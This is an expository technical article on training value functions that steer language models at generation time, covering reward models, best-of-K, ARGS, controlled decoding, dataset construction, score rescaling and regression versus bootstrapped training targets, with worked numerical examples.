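# Training value functions for language model alignment on continuations scored by a reward model

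## Reward models, continuations and value functions

A language model writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one and appends it to the text. The model learns these probabilities from large amounts of human writing, so they reproduce what people tend to write, including plenty that is unhelpful, false or harmful. Alignment, in this field's fairly narrow sense, means shifting the model's output towards responses that people judge to be good.

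Some alignment methods retrain the language model, while others leave it unchanged and steer it as it writes. Steering requires predicting from a partial response how good the full response will probably be. A value function is a second model that makes this prediction. To train one, researchers have the language model complete many partial responses, score each completed response with a reward model, and fit the value function to predict those scores from the partial responses alone.

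The base model is the language model before any steering or further training. A prefix is a prompt plus the part of the response written so far. A continuation, which some papers call a rollout, is text that a model samples to complete a prefix.

### How a reward model learns to score responses

Reward models come from comparisons. Annotators read two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. The standard way to turn such marks into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for ranking items by paired comparison. It gives every item a hidden strength p > 0 and sets the probability that a judge picks item 1 over item 2 at p₁/(p₁ + p₂). Writing each strength as p = eʳ, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out, lets the score r take any value, positive or negative, and the probability becomes

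$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the two responses, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. Equal scores give y₁ a 50% chance of being preferred, a one-point lead gives it 73%, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. Training minimizes −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the response the annotator preferred and y_l is the other one. The loss is 0.13 when y_w leads by two points and 2.13 when y_l does, so misranked pairs affect the model's updates most.

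Reward models are far from perfect at predicting human preferences. *ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) trained a reward model on HH-RLHF, a public dataset with 112,000 training comparisons of responses for helpfulness and harmlessness. The model agreed with the annotators on 74.58% of the validation pairs.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding five points to the score of every response to one prompt leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged. For this reason, Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, treat two reward functions as equivalent when they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. If a response to one prompt scores 3 and a response to another scores 1, the first is therefore not necessarily better. The scores can still rank candidates for the same prompt, which is all that steering requires.

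The reward model gives one score per finished response for two reasons. First, annotators compared whole responses, so their judgments only provide information about complete texts. Second, developers build the reward model from a language model by adding a small linear layer that turns the model's internal state at the last token into a single number. The network will also output a number for half a response, but it wasn't trained to score partial responses.

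### Best-of-K and KL divergence

The most direct way to use a reward model is best-of-K: sample K complete responses from the base model, score them all and keep the highest. The reward model scores only complete responses, as it was trained to do, and the method is hard to beat. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared it with several alternatives on UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions. Best-of-10 reached an average reward of 1.15, while no method that generated a single response averaged above 0.21. These averages are themselves reward model scores, which favors a method that selects by reward. Best-of-K also has to generate K full responses for each one it delivers, and the user sees nothing until all of them are complete.

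Selection of this kind changes which responses come out, and KL divergence measures by how much. For a steered model π and a base model π_base it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

KL divergence is the average log ratio of a response's probability under the steered model to its probability under the base model, taken over responses drawn from the steered model. It is zero when the two distributions are the same. For best-of-K, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, use the upper bound log K − (K − 1)/K, which is 1.40 for K = 10 and 3.62 for K = 100, so drawing ten times as many responses raises the bound by only about 2.2. They treat KL divergence as a proxy for damage to the model's other abilities, so a method that gains more reward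 at the same KL divergence counts as better.

### What a value function predicts

A reward model's score becomes available after the last token, and the base model has to choose the next token long before that. What matters about a candidate token is the set of finished responses that it is likely to lead to. The value function puts a number on this:

$$V(x,y_{\le t})=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x,\,y_{\le t})}\big[r(x,y_{\le t},z)\big]$$

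The prefix is the prompt x plus the first t tokens of the response, and z is a continuation. V is the average score of all the continuations the base model might write, each weighted by its probability.

The value of a prefix depends on which model continues it, so the definition of a value function has to name that model. Suppose the base model continues a prefix to an answer that scores 4 in 70% of cases and to one that scores −1 in the rest. The value of the prefix is the expected score, 2.5. If a stronger model reaches the better answer 95% of the time from the same prefix, the value under the same reward model is 3.75.

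The value of a prefix equals the average value after one more token, weighted by the base model's probabilities. Sampling from the base model therefore yields no average gain in value from one token to the next, and any improvement has to come from moving probability towards tokens whose value is above that average. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) gives the expected score of a prefix's continuations as the best possible score for that prefix, provided that the search commits to one prefix and returns one completion of it. A search that finishes several responses and returns the best one can benefit from favouring prefixes with a wide spread of outcomes, but the average does not measure that spread.

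On math problems, the reward is often 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, so the value is the probability of getting the answer right. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines the quality of a partial solution this way and treats it as a hidden quantity that a finite number of sampled continuations can only estimate.

*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) trains a reward model's intermediate scores towards the expected final score, and gives an example of how they should change during a response. When the prompt asks for the capital of Italy, the score falls if the response opens with "It is", because the reward model gives direct answers higher scores. It jumps once "Rome" appears and falls again if "Rome" is extended to "Rome, GA".

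### Three ways to judge a prefix

Nobody can compute V exactly, since the number of possible endings grows exponentially with their length. The option that needs the least preparation is to hand the unfinished text to the reward model as though it were complete. This is what ARGS (Alignment as Reward-Guided Search) does. At each step the base model proposes its k likeliest tokens, the reward model scores the text so far with each candidate appended, and the method computes

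$$s(v)=\mathrm{LM}(v\mid \text{prefix})+w\cdot r(\text{prefix},v)$$

where LM is the base model's own output for token v and w sets the strength of the steering. The greedy version takes the token with the highest sum, and a second version samples among the candidates. The cost is k reward-model calls per token. With k = 10 and a base model of 2.7 billion parameters, Khanov and colleagues measured 1.9 times the usual generation time. On a 7-billion-parameter model the average reward rose by 19.56% over ordinary greedy decoding, and GPT-4, acting as judge, rated the ARGS response as good or better in 64.33% of comparisons. The same reward model did the steering and the measuring, so the GPT-4 figure is the more informative of the two. ARGS remains in use as a point of comparison, for instance in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026).

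Rashid and colleagues prove that a reward model's score for a partial response need not mean anything. They write the score of a text as a sum of contributions from its tokens. Preference data on complete responses constrain only the totals, so infinitely many ways of dividing a total among the tokens fit the data equally well. In their extreme case, every prefix scores zero and the last token contributes the entire reward. Such a model satisfies the Bradley-Terry loss perfectly, but it would give ARGS no guidance until the final token.

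This claim is correct about the loss but weaker for actual reward models. A neural network applies the same weights to texts of every length, so some of what it learned from complete responses will carry over to partial ones. For example, an answer that turns abusive in its second sentence will probably score badly even if the third is cut off. There is little evidence on how much carries over. Rashid and colleagues cut pairs of summaries to 25%, 50% or 75% of their length and asked two people which partial summary looked more promising. The reward model agreed with them 50%, 43% and 50% of the time, respectively, compared with 80% on full summaries. But the test used only 40 examples, about ten per length, and people also find it hard to guess which of two fragments is better.

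*Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) reports a more favourable result. Over 50 prompts, the correlation between a reward model's score for the partial text and its score for the finished text was 0.51 after the first block of tokens and 0.97 after the third. This result can be consistent with the earlier finding, which compared partial scores with human judgement rather than with the reward model's later output. Even here, partial scores are least reliable at the start, when most of the response is still unwritten. *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* (2025) also points out that reward models penalise malformed text, so a cut in the middle of a word can lower the score of a good response.

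In the original ARGS experiments, average reward rose and then fell as w increased, which fits the sceptical view. If the partial scores accurately predicted the final score, giving them more weight should not have lowered it so soon, though a large w also pushes the model into text it would rarely write. Khanov and colleagues suspect that a high weight favours short-term reward. The obvious fix is to train the reward model on truncated responses as well. Rashid and colleagues did this and got an average reward of 2.06 on summarization, compared with 1.57 for ARGS under the same greedy decoding. *From Outcomes to Processes* (2025) takes a similar approach and discards truncated pairs whose ranking contradicts that of the full responses.

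Sampling new continuations follows the definition of V much more closely. For each candidate token, the base model writes one or more complete endings, the reward model scores the finished responses, and their average score estimates the value. The reward model then scores only the kind of text it was trained on. But generating the endings takes a lot of computation. With ten candidates per step and one ending each, the base model must generate about 81,000 extra tokens for a 128-token response. Xu and colleagues timed a method of this type, Transfer-Q, with a base model and a reward model of 7 billion parameters each. It took 130.53 seconds to generate 128 tokens, about 17 times as long as ARGS (7.74 seconds), even with the endings cut to 20 tokens to save time. Cutting the endings also brings back the problem of scoring unfinished text. In GPT-4 comparisons with a retrained model, Transfer-Q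 had a win rate of 33.72% and ARGS 26.89%, counting ties as half a win.

The score of a single ending is also a noisy estimate of a candidate's value. If the scores of different endings for the same candidate have a standard deviation of 2 points, one score is typically off by about 2 points, and reducing the error to half a point takes 16 endings for every candidate at every step.

Learning a value function in advance moves this computation to a training phase. Researchers generate and score the continuations once, and afterwards a single pass through the trained model replaces them. The computation needed for that pass depends on the size of the scorer. *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (Deng and Raffel, 2023) introduced a scorer that can store its computations for earlier tokens and process only the new one, so with k candidates and m tokens, the work grows as km instead of km². This scorer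 learned from human-annotated text rather than sampled continuations, but it adds the same kind of computation during decoding as a value function would. Steering a 65-billion-parameter model with a small GPT-2 model took about 3% more computation, while steering GPT-2 Large took 3.4 times as much as running it unsteered.

The method gives up exactness, because a learned value function only estimates the reward that one particular base model's continuations will receive. Rashid and colleagues object that every new base model needs new continuations and a new round of training. Mudgal and colleagues report that their value function kept its benefits on a base model not used in training, so the dependence on the base model may be weaker in practice than the definition suggests. Rashid and colleagues also tested a value function trained on continuations. On summarization it reached an average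 reward of only 0.32, well below the 1.57 of ARGS, and on UltraFeedback the two were about level. These are a competitor's runs of the method, on 100 samples per task, but they are a reason not to assume that its better training target will produce better results.

### From attribute classifiers to value functions

The idea of scoring a prefix by its probable future is older than its use with reward models. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, wanted to make a language model produce text with a given attribute, such as formality, without retraining it. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the next token given that the finished text will have attribute a is proportional to a product of two terms:

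$$P(x_i\mid x_{1:i-1},a)\;\propto\;P(a\mid x_{1:i})\,P(x_i\mid x_{1:i-1})$$

The base model already supplies the second term. For the first, Yang and Klein trained a classifier on prefixes, each labelled according to its complete text, so the classifier learned to predict whether the finished text would have the attribute. In one test, the system had to complete couplets from Shakespeare's sonnets with the right metre and rhyme. In one couplet, it needed a rhyme for "fear" on the tenth syllable. It could have written "clear" straight after the seventh, but it wrote "pretty" first, which put "clear" on the tenth. The system met all the formal requirements in 44% of cases, compared with none for the unsteered model and 21% for a fine-tuned one.

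In a 2023 preprint, Mudgal and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no label with a numerical reward. The FUDGE classifier is a value function for a reward of 1 when the attribute is present and 0 when it is absent, provided that its training texts come from the base model. This condition held for metre and topic, because Yang and Klein sampled 10 million texts from the same GPT-2 model they steered. It did not hold for formality. That classifier was trained on sentences written by people, so it predicted whether a sentence would be formal if a person finished it, but the text it steered came from a translation model.

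## How the training dataset is sampled and scored

A value function predicts how a particular base model's continuations will score, so its training texts have to come from that model. Researchers usually sample complete responses, score each one and cut the responses into prefixes. Three methods do this in nearly the same way. *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization* (Han, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) trains a separate network that reads the text so far, and uses its predictions to adjust the base model's token probabilities. *Aligning Large Language Models with Representation Editing* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces RE-Control, which trains a small network on the base model's internal states. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) follows Mudgal and colleagues' controlled decoding but changes the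 scores before training.

### The procedure

1. Choose N prompts that resemble the ones the model will receive in use.
2. For each prompt, sample M complete responses from the base model, at a fixed temperature and up to a maximum length.
3. Give each response and its prompt to the reward model, and record the score.
4. If necessary, rescale the scores.
5. Cut each response into its prefixes, one per token, and store every prefix with the score of the whole response. The prefix can be stored as text or as the base model's hidden state (the list of numbers that the network computes at that token).

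With 10,000 prompts, 10 responses each and 128 tokens per response, this produces 12.8 million scored prefixes from 100,000 reward-model calls.

Step 5 labels a prefix with the score of the full response it came from. This is valid because sampling a whole response from the base model is the same as sampling a prefix and then letting the base model continue it. The prefix's value is therefore the average score of all the responses that share it. A single score can be well above or below this average, but it is an unbiased estimate of it.

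### Prompts

Most prompts come from existing preference datasets such as HH-RLHF. RE-Control uses only the prompts and samples new responses, leaving out the response pairs that annotators compared. *Pref-CTRL* (2026), an extension of RE-Control, criticizes it for neglecting these pairwise preferences. The criticism is fair for the value function's own training, but the reward model that scored the new responses was trained on HH-RLHF comparisons, so the preferences affect the value function indirectly.

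It is unclear how closely the training prompts have to match the prompts used later. Wang and colleagues trained a value function on prompts from SHP, a dataset of Reddit posts, and it earned a higher reward than the alternatives on both HH-RLHF and HarmfulQA, a set of malicious questions. When they used Llama3-8B-Instruct as the base model, however, ordinary controlled decoding brought no meaningful gain, even after they tried other reward models, learning rates and network designs. They suggest that the responses to the training prompts may have differed too much from those to the test prompts.

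### The model, the temperature and M

The base model stays fixed, so one round of sampling is enough. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for retraining language models, keeps updating the model, so its value function has to be adjusted to match. Han and colleagues attribute PPO's instability partly to this. However, a steered model will generate some prefixes that the base model rarely generates, and a dataset from a single round contains few examples of them. Some methods sample again from the steered model for this reason.

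Sampling requires only the base model's output, so the procedure works for models whose weights are private. Han and colleagues collected GPT-3.5's responses to 8,000 queries that called for a home-search tool, scored each response by whether it succeeded, and trained a one-billion-parameter value function on the results. Methods that read the base model's hidden states, such as RE-Control, can't be used when the weights are private.

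Temperature controls how strongly sampling favours likely tokens. At temperature T, a token with probability p is sampled with probability proportional to p^(1/T). Han and colleagues sampled at 0.7, which turns a 90% to 10% split between two tokens into roughly 96% to 4%. Their value function therefore predicts the average score of responses sampled at 0.7. The same prefix can have a different value at another temperature. Lower temperatures produce fewer incoherent responses but less variety. At temperature zero, all M responses to a prompt would be identical, and the dataset would contain no information about which choices lead to better endings.

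For a fixed total number of responses, sampling more responses per prompt (M) means covering fewer prompts. Kong and colleagues used M = 1 and Wang and colleagues used M = 10. A dataset of 100,000 responses covers 100,000 prompts at M = 1 and 10,000 at M = 10. Covering more prompts helps the value function with unfamiliar ones. But with one response per prompt, a high score may mean either that the response is good or that every response to that prompt scores high. A second response to the same prompt helps distinguish between these explanations.

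### The scale of the scores

Reward models use very different scales. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B with the ARGS method and a reward model called Skywork-Qwen. The responses averaged 3.23 under Skywork-Qwen and −4.58 under UltraRM-13B, another reward model.

Adding a constant to every score doesn't change steering, but multiplying the scores does. For example, doubling every score has the same effect as doubling the weight on the value function. Differences between prompts also complicate training, because the network has to learn the typical score for each prompt, which doesn't help it choose between two tokens for the same prompt.

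With several responses per prompt, developers can rescale the scores prompt by prompt. Wang and colleagues compared three ways to do this:

- Min-max rescaling maps the lowest of the M scores to 0 and the highest to a chosen maximum B. It is sensitive to outliers. With B = 1, the scores 1, 2, 3 and 13 become 0, 0.08, 0.17 and 1, so the three ordinary responses end up almost level.
- Mean-std rescaling subtracts the average of the M scores and divides by their standard deviation. If the responses to a prompt are nearly equal in quality, this stretches trivial differences until they look as large as real ones.
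- Their own method replaces each score r with

$$\tilde r=B\,\sigma\big(\alpha(r-m)\big)$$

Here m is a threshold computed from the prompt's M scores, and α sets how sharply the new score rises around m. Scores well below m end up near 0, and scores well above m end up near B.

The table gives the average reward that controlled decoding reached with each set of training scores. The base model was Qwen3-8B, and Skywork-Qwen scored all the final responses on its original scale.

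| Training scores | HH-RLHF | SHP |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model without steering) | 2.76 | 2.95 |
| Original scores | 3.09 | 3.10 |
| Min-max | 3.17 | 3.09 |
| Mean-std | 3.00 | 2.65 |
| Threshold | 3.23 | 3.37 |

On SHP, mean-std rescaling left the steered model worse than the base model. The comparison is somewhat unfair because Wang and colleagues chose the steering weight that worked best with the original scores and then used it for every method. Adjusting B could compensate for this in the min-max and threshold methods, but mean-std has no such setting. The result is therefore better evidence that the scale of the scores matters than that mean-std rescaling is a bad method.

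The threshold method also changes what the value function predicts. Suppose one prefix leads to scores of 0 and 10 equally often, and another always leads to a score of 4. The first prefix has the higher average, 5 against 4. With a threshold of 3 and a sharp transition, the first prefix's new scores are 0 and B, which average B/2, while the second prefix's new score is always B. The second prefix now ranks higher because the new average depends on how often the original scores exceed the threshold. Min-max and mean-std rescaling can't reverse the order of two prefixes of the same prompt, since each is a linear transformation.

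### Responses that never finish

A model ends a response by producing an end marker. Developers also set a maximum length, and some responses are cut off there before they are complete. Kong and colleagues set the limit at 128 tokens, or about a hundred words. Their paper prints a Vicuna-7B response about lying one's way to the top of an organization that stops right after the "3." of a numbered list.

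The dataset needs a rule for responses that are cut off at the length limit, and all the options have problems. Han and colleagues define the reward as the score of the text when the model either produces the end marker or reaches the limit. This scores a truncated response as though it were complete, which reintroduces the problem of using a reward model to score unfinished text. Discarding truncated responses avoids this but biases the dataset towards short ones. A prefix that usually leads to a long answer would be represented only by its occasional short continuations.

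A third option is to give unfinished responses a score of zero. Kong and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both define the reward as zero for any text that doesn't end in the end marker. This is harmless for intermediate steps, since it only means that the reward arrives at the end, but it would be arbitrary as a score for truncated responses. A zero is a penalty for length when typical responses score around 3, but a large bonus when they score around −4.6, in which case the value function would learn to assign higher values to rambling responses. The cleanest solution is to set a length limit high enough that few responses reach it, though this requires generating more text.

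### One score per response or several per prefix

In the procedure above, all the prefixes of a response share one score. If a 128-token response scores 2.0, the dataset contains 128 prefixes with a score of 2.0, including the first few words, which might have led to a much worse response. These scores are not independent, so if the last sentence happened to be unusually good, all of them are too high. The 12.8 million prefixes in the earlier example therefore have only 100,000 separate scores.

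The alternative is branching, or sampling several continuations from one prefix and averaging their scores. If the scores have a standard deviation of s, the mean of K scores has a standard error of s/√K. Averaging eight scores therefore reduces the typical error to about 35% of a single score's error.

This precision takes a lot of compute. If developers take the same 100,000 responses and branch 8 continuations at 20 positions in each, they need 100,000 × 20 × 8 = 16 million reward-model calls. They also have to generate the continuations, which average about 64 tokens if the positions are spread evenly over a 128-token response.

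| | One score per response | Branching |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-model calls | 100,000 | 16 million |
| Tokens generated | 12.8 million | about 1 billion |
| Prefixes with a score | 12.8 million | 2 million |
| Scores per prefix | usually 1 | 8 |

At 100 scores per second, 100,000 calls take 17 minutes and 16 million take about 44 hours. With 100,000 calls, branching on this pattern would cover only 625 responses, or about 62 prompts with ten responses each. For training, many noisy scores on varied text are usually a better use of the calls, because a network fitted to all of them can average out much of the noise across similar prefixes. The shared-score method also provides a little averaging near the start of a response without extra calls. All ten responses to a prompt begin from the same point, so the prompt itself has ten scores, and any opening words they share have several.

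Branching is more useful for testing. Han and colleagues trained on one score per response but built their validation set by branching. They generated ten completions of each half-finished response and used the average reward as the correct answer. Single scores would have made it hard to tell how accurate the value function was. If the scores from one prefix have a standard deviation of 2, even a perfect value function has a mean squared error of 4 against single scores, but only 0.4 against averages of ten. With averages, most of a real model's measured error would therefore come from its own inaccurate predictions.

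### Datasets in practice

Published datasets range from thousands of prompts to hundreds of thousands. Han and colleagues found that accuracy improved as the training set grew from 32,000 to 64,000 to 96,000 examples. To control the style of short explanations, they used 15,000 topics as prompts. They scored the responses with a formality classifier in one version and a simple function of length in another, so the scorer doesn't have to be a model of human preferences.

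For RE-Control, Kong and colleagues sampled one response to each training prompt in HH-RLHF. They count 161,000 training samples, more than the 112,000 in the version that Khanov and colleagues used. The dataset consists of hidden states, responses and rewards, and the hidden states take up most of the space. Vicuna-7B's last layer produces 4,096 numbers per token, or about 8 kilobytes at 16-bit precision. If every response were 128 tokens long, the states would take up about 169 gigabytes and the response text well under one gigabyte. Storing the states can still make sense because Kong and colleagues trained for 100 epochs (passes through the dataset), and without stored states they would have to run the 7-billion-parameter model again for each pass.

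Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space*, report that RE-Control used 349,000 prompts to build its SHP dataset. At the same length and precision, the states for those prompts would take up about 366 gigabytes. Kanai and colleagues cite the storage and training time as reasons to avoid a value function. Their own method instead searches for a good response to each prompt by repeated sampling, which moves the computation from training to use and repeats it for every new prompt.

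For their tests with Llama3-8B-Instruct, Wang and colleagues describe a dataset of 10,000 prompts with 10 responses each, or 100,000 prompt-response pairs. The same appendix later gives the size as 10,000 pairs, so the dataset may have been a tenth as large. They first scored the responses with the reward model Skywork-Llama, then scored the same responses with UltraRM-13B. They could reuse the responses because these depend only on the base model. A new reward model requires only new scores and a newly trained value function.

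Scoring the same responses with a different reward model can change the dataset a great deal. Wang and colleagues had two reward models rank ten Qwen3 responses to each of 300 prompts. The models ordered 31% of the response pairs differently and chose the same best response for only 35.7% of the prompts.

### An example with two prefixes

Suppose a user asks whether a business plan will work. Prefix A begins a direct answer, and prefix B opens by flattering the user. The base model continues each prefix four times, and the reward model scores the eight finished responses.

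| | Scores | Mean | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix A (direct answer) | 2.0, 1.0, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Prefix B (flattering opening) | 2.5, 1.5, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 |

The scores for each prefix have a standard deviation of 0.41, so the standard error of each mean is 0.41/√4, or about 0.2. The means differ by 0.5, with a standard error of 0.29 for the difference. B therefore probably has the higher value, but four continuations of each prefix are too few to be sure. If 16 continuations of each gave the same means and spread, the standard error of the difference would fall to 0.14, and the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance.

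The comparison is less reliable with only one score per prefix. Drawing one of the four scores at random for each prefix gives 16 possible pairs. B scores higher in 11 of them, the two tie in 4, and A scores higher in 1. All of these scores come from the reward model and may not match the prefixes' true quality.

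## How one score becomes a training target for every token

The dataset gives each prefix the score of one finished response, but a value function has to predict the average score over all the ways the base model might finish the response. Training methods differ mainly in the target, which is the number the network learns to predict for a given prefix.

### Regression on the final score

The direct method uses the final score as the target for every prefix of the response. For a response y of T tokens, the loss is

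$$\ell(\theta)=\frac12\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(V_\theta(x,y_{\le t})-r(x,y)\big)^2$$

where V_θ is the value network and θ stands for its parameters. Mudgal and colleagues call this method CD-FUDGE, because Yang and Klein's classifier also learned from labels for whole texts.

Many of these targets are far from the true value, especially for the first few words. The network can't reproduce them, however, because it sees only the prefix. If two responses share an opening and score 1 and 3, the network receives the same input with two different targets, and the prediction with the lowest squared error is 2. More generally, let R be the score of a random continuation of some prefix. For any prediction v,

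$$\mathbb{E}\big[(v-R)^2\big]=\big(v-\mathbb{E}[R]\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}(R)$$

The variance doesn't depend on v, so the error is lowest when v equals the expected score, which is the value of the prefix. In the business-plan example, the continuations of prefix A scored 2.0, 1.0, 1.5 and 1.5. Predicting their mean of 1.5 gives a mean squared error of 0.125, the lowest possible, while predicting 2.0 gives 0.375. Even a perfect value function therefore has a training loss above zero.

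This result depends on squaring the error. Minimizing the absolute error would give the median instead. If a prefix leads to a score of 0 in 60% of cases and 5 in the rest, the median is 0 and the value is 2.

A network's predictions for different prefixes can't be fitted separately, because they share the same parameters, but the noise in the scores still cancels on average. For one prefix, the gradient of the loss is (V_θ − r)∇V_θ. Averaging over the base model's continuations of that prefix replaces r with the true value V, so the average gradient is the same as if V had been the target.

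Mudgal and colleagues build on this in their Theorem 3.1, which states that, under regularity assumptions and with responses drawn from the base model, stochastic gradient descent on the CD-FUDGE loss converges to a stationary point (where the gradient is zero) of the loss that uses the true values. The formal version assumes that the loss changes at a bounded rate, the gradients are bounded on average, and the loss satisfies the Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality, which makes every stationary point a global minimum. Nobody has shown that deep networks satisfy this inequality in general, so the theorem is better evidence that the method has the right objective than that training will reach it.

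The loss gives every token equal weight, so long responses contribute more terms than short ones. Dividing each response's loss by its length changes what the network learns. Suppose a prefix leads equally often to a 50-token response that scores 1 and a 200-token response that scores 3. The value of the prefix is 2. After the division, the short response counts four times as much as the long one at the prefix, and the prediction that minimizes the loss falls to 1.4.

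### Bootstrapping

The value of a prefix equals the average value after one more token. Unlike the direct method, bootstrapping uses this fact by taking the network's own predictions for later prefixes as targets for earlier ones. At the end of the response, the target is the reward model's score.

CD-Q, which Mudgal and colleagues introduced alongside CD-FUDGE, averages over every possible next token:

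$$v_t=\sum_{z}\pi_{\text{base}}(z\mid x,y_{\le t})\,V_\theta(x,y_{\le t},z)$$

If the text already ends with the end marker, the target is the reward model's score. The loss is again the squared difference between prediction and target. During each update, the training code treats v_t as a constant. Otherwise the network could reduce the loss by moving its later predictions towards its earlier ones, although the later ones are closer to the actual score.

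CD-Q weights the next tokens by the base model's probabilities, so its training responses can come from any source, including people. But it needs those probabilities during training, along with a predicted value for every token in the vocabulary. The convergence theorem doesn't cover CD-Q. For its convergence, Mudgal and colleagues cite other work on a modified version of the procedure.

RE-Control replaces the average with a single sample. Its target is the network's prediction after the token that the base model actually wrote, except at the last step, where the target is the reward model's score. This needs only one prediction per target, and on average it gives the same target as CD-Q if the base model wrote the responses.

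Value Augmented Sampling, the method of Han and colleagues, uses TD(λ), where TD stands for temporal difference. TD(λ) mixes the next prediction with the target for the next prefix:

$$G_t=(1-\lambda)\,V_\theta(x,y_{\le t+1})+\lambda\,G_{t+1}$$

For the last prefix before the end marker, G is the reward model's score. Setting λ = 0 gives RE-Control's target, and λ = 1 gives the direct method. Han and colleagues used λ = 0.95 for most tasks and 0.98 for teaching GPT-3.5 to use a search tool. The formula in their appendix lacks a term and appears to be a misprint, so the formula above is the standard form.

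Suppose a user asks whether a plan will work, the base model answers "Probably not." and the reward model scores the answer 2.0. CD-Q also needs the alternatives:

- After "Probably", the base model writes "not" 60% of the time and "yes" 40% of the time. The network currently predicts 0.5 for "Probably yes".
- After "Probably not", it writes a full stop or a comma equally often. The network predicts 1.2 for the version with the comma.
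- After "Probably not.", it ends the response 70% of the time and otherwise starts another sentence. The network predicts 2.0 for the finished answer and 1.0 for the longer one.

The table shows the target that each method would use for the next update.

| Prefix | Current prediction | Direct | CD-Q | RE-Control | TD(λ), λ = 0.5 | TD(λ), λ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.93 |
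| Probably not | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.98 |
| Probably not. | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The direct method pulls all three predictions towards 2.0, and only other responses that begin with "Probably" can correct this. CD-Q accounts for the alternatives immediately, but relies on the network's current estimates of them. In RE-Control, the score of 2.0 at first affects only the prediction for the last prefix. It reaches the earlier predictions in later updates, as the prediction for each prefix becomes the target for the one before. This may be one reason why Kong and colleagues needed 100 passes through their data, though a network that generalizes between similar prefixes can carry the score back by more than one token per pass.

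### Variance and bias

Bootstrapping reduces the noise in the targets. Suppose the next token leads equally often to prefixes with values of 1 and 2, and the scores from each prefix have a variance of 4. The direct target then has a variance of 4.25, of which 0.25 comes from the next token and 4 from everything after it. If the network predicts both prefixes' values correctly, RE-Control's target has a variance of 0.25. CD-Q's target has zero variance because it also averages over the next token.

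The disadvantage of bootstrapping is bias. If the network overestimates the value of a later prefix, the target for the prefix before it will be too high, and the error can spread towards the start of the response. The direct method's targets don't depend on the network's predictions, so they can't pass on such errors. More data reduces the effect of noise, but it doesn't remove bias unless the later predictions also improve.

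In TD(λ), λ controls this trade-off, and its effect depends on the length of the response. The actual score has weight λᵏ in the target for a prefix that ends k tokens before the last one, and the network's own predictions make up the rest. With λ = 0.95, the score's weight is 36% at 20 tokens and 0.6% at 100 tokens. With λ = 0.98, it is 13% at 100 tokens. A setting that is close to the direct method for a one-sentence summary is therefore close to pure bootstrapping for the opening of a long answer.

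An experiment by Han and colleagues suggests that bias can outweigh the benefit of a less noisy target. They trained a network with 32,000 outputs, one for each token in Llama 2's vocabulary, to improve summaries. In one version, the targets averaged the network's estimates over the whole vocabulary, as in CD-Q. In the other, they used only the estimate for the sampled token, and this version performed much better. Han and colleagues suspect that the estimates for rare tokens were poor because these tokens hardly appeared in the training data, so their outputs received few corrections. The average includes all of these estimates, while sampling mostly picks common tokens. Ignoring unlikely tokens during generation also helped, which fits this explanation.

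The best of several other network designs tested still did worse than a value function that reads each candidate token as part of the text. That value function passes every token through the same parameters, so a rare token doesn't have its own output that training has barely changed. The result is evidence against using the CD-Q target with networks that score the whole vocabulary at once, but it may not hold for other designs.

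### What the comparisons found

Mudgal and colleagues compared CD-Q with CD-FUDGE on a reward they could measure exactly, the logarithm of response length. They trained both on Reddit conversations with PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model, and had them predict the length of finished responses in the test set. CD-FUDGE's predictions were much noisier. It also did worse when used to choose between blocks of text, and they suspect the noise was the reason.

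This test used complete responses, but a value function is meant to judge incomplete ones, so the test doesn't directly show which method predicts better partway through a response. It does suggest that the noisy targets for early prefixes also worsened the network's predictions for finished text, where the correct answer is certain.

With a learned reward for helpfulness and harmlessness, the difference disappeared. Mudgal and colleagues used both value functions to predict which of two responses annotators had preferred. On test data, CD-FUDGE was right for 62.9% of pairs and CD-Q for 63.1%, while the reward model that scored their training data was right for 70.9%. With 1,500 pairs, the standard error of each figure is over one percentage point, so the gap between the two methods is within sampling error. Both also substantially improved the base model's responses when used to choose between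 blocks. The advantage that bootstrapping showed with the length reward may not extend to rewards that are harder to predict.

Han and colleagues compared an intermediate λ with each end of the range, but on different tasks. Setting λ to 0 made summaries slightly worse. On dialogue, the intermediate λ gained more reward at the same KL divergence than λ = 1, a version they call Online FUDGE. Nobody has shown that the intermediate value, 0.95, is the right choice for other response lengths.

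Larger datasets made the value functions of Han and colleagues more accurate, and steering with them then earned more reward.

| Training examples | Validation error (mean squared) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 0.852 | 0.287 |
| 64,000 | 0.811 | 0.355 |
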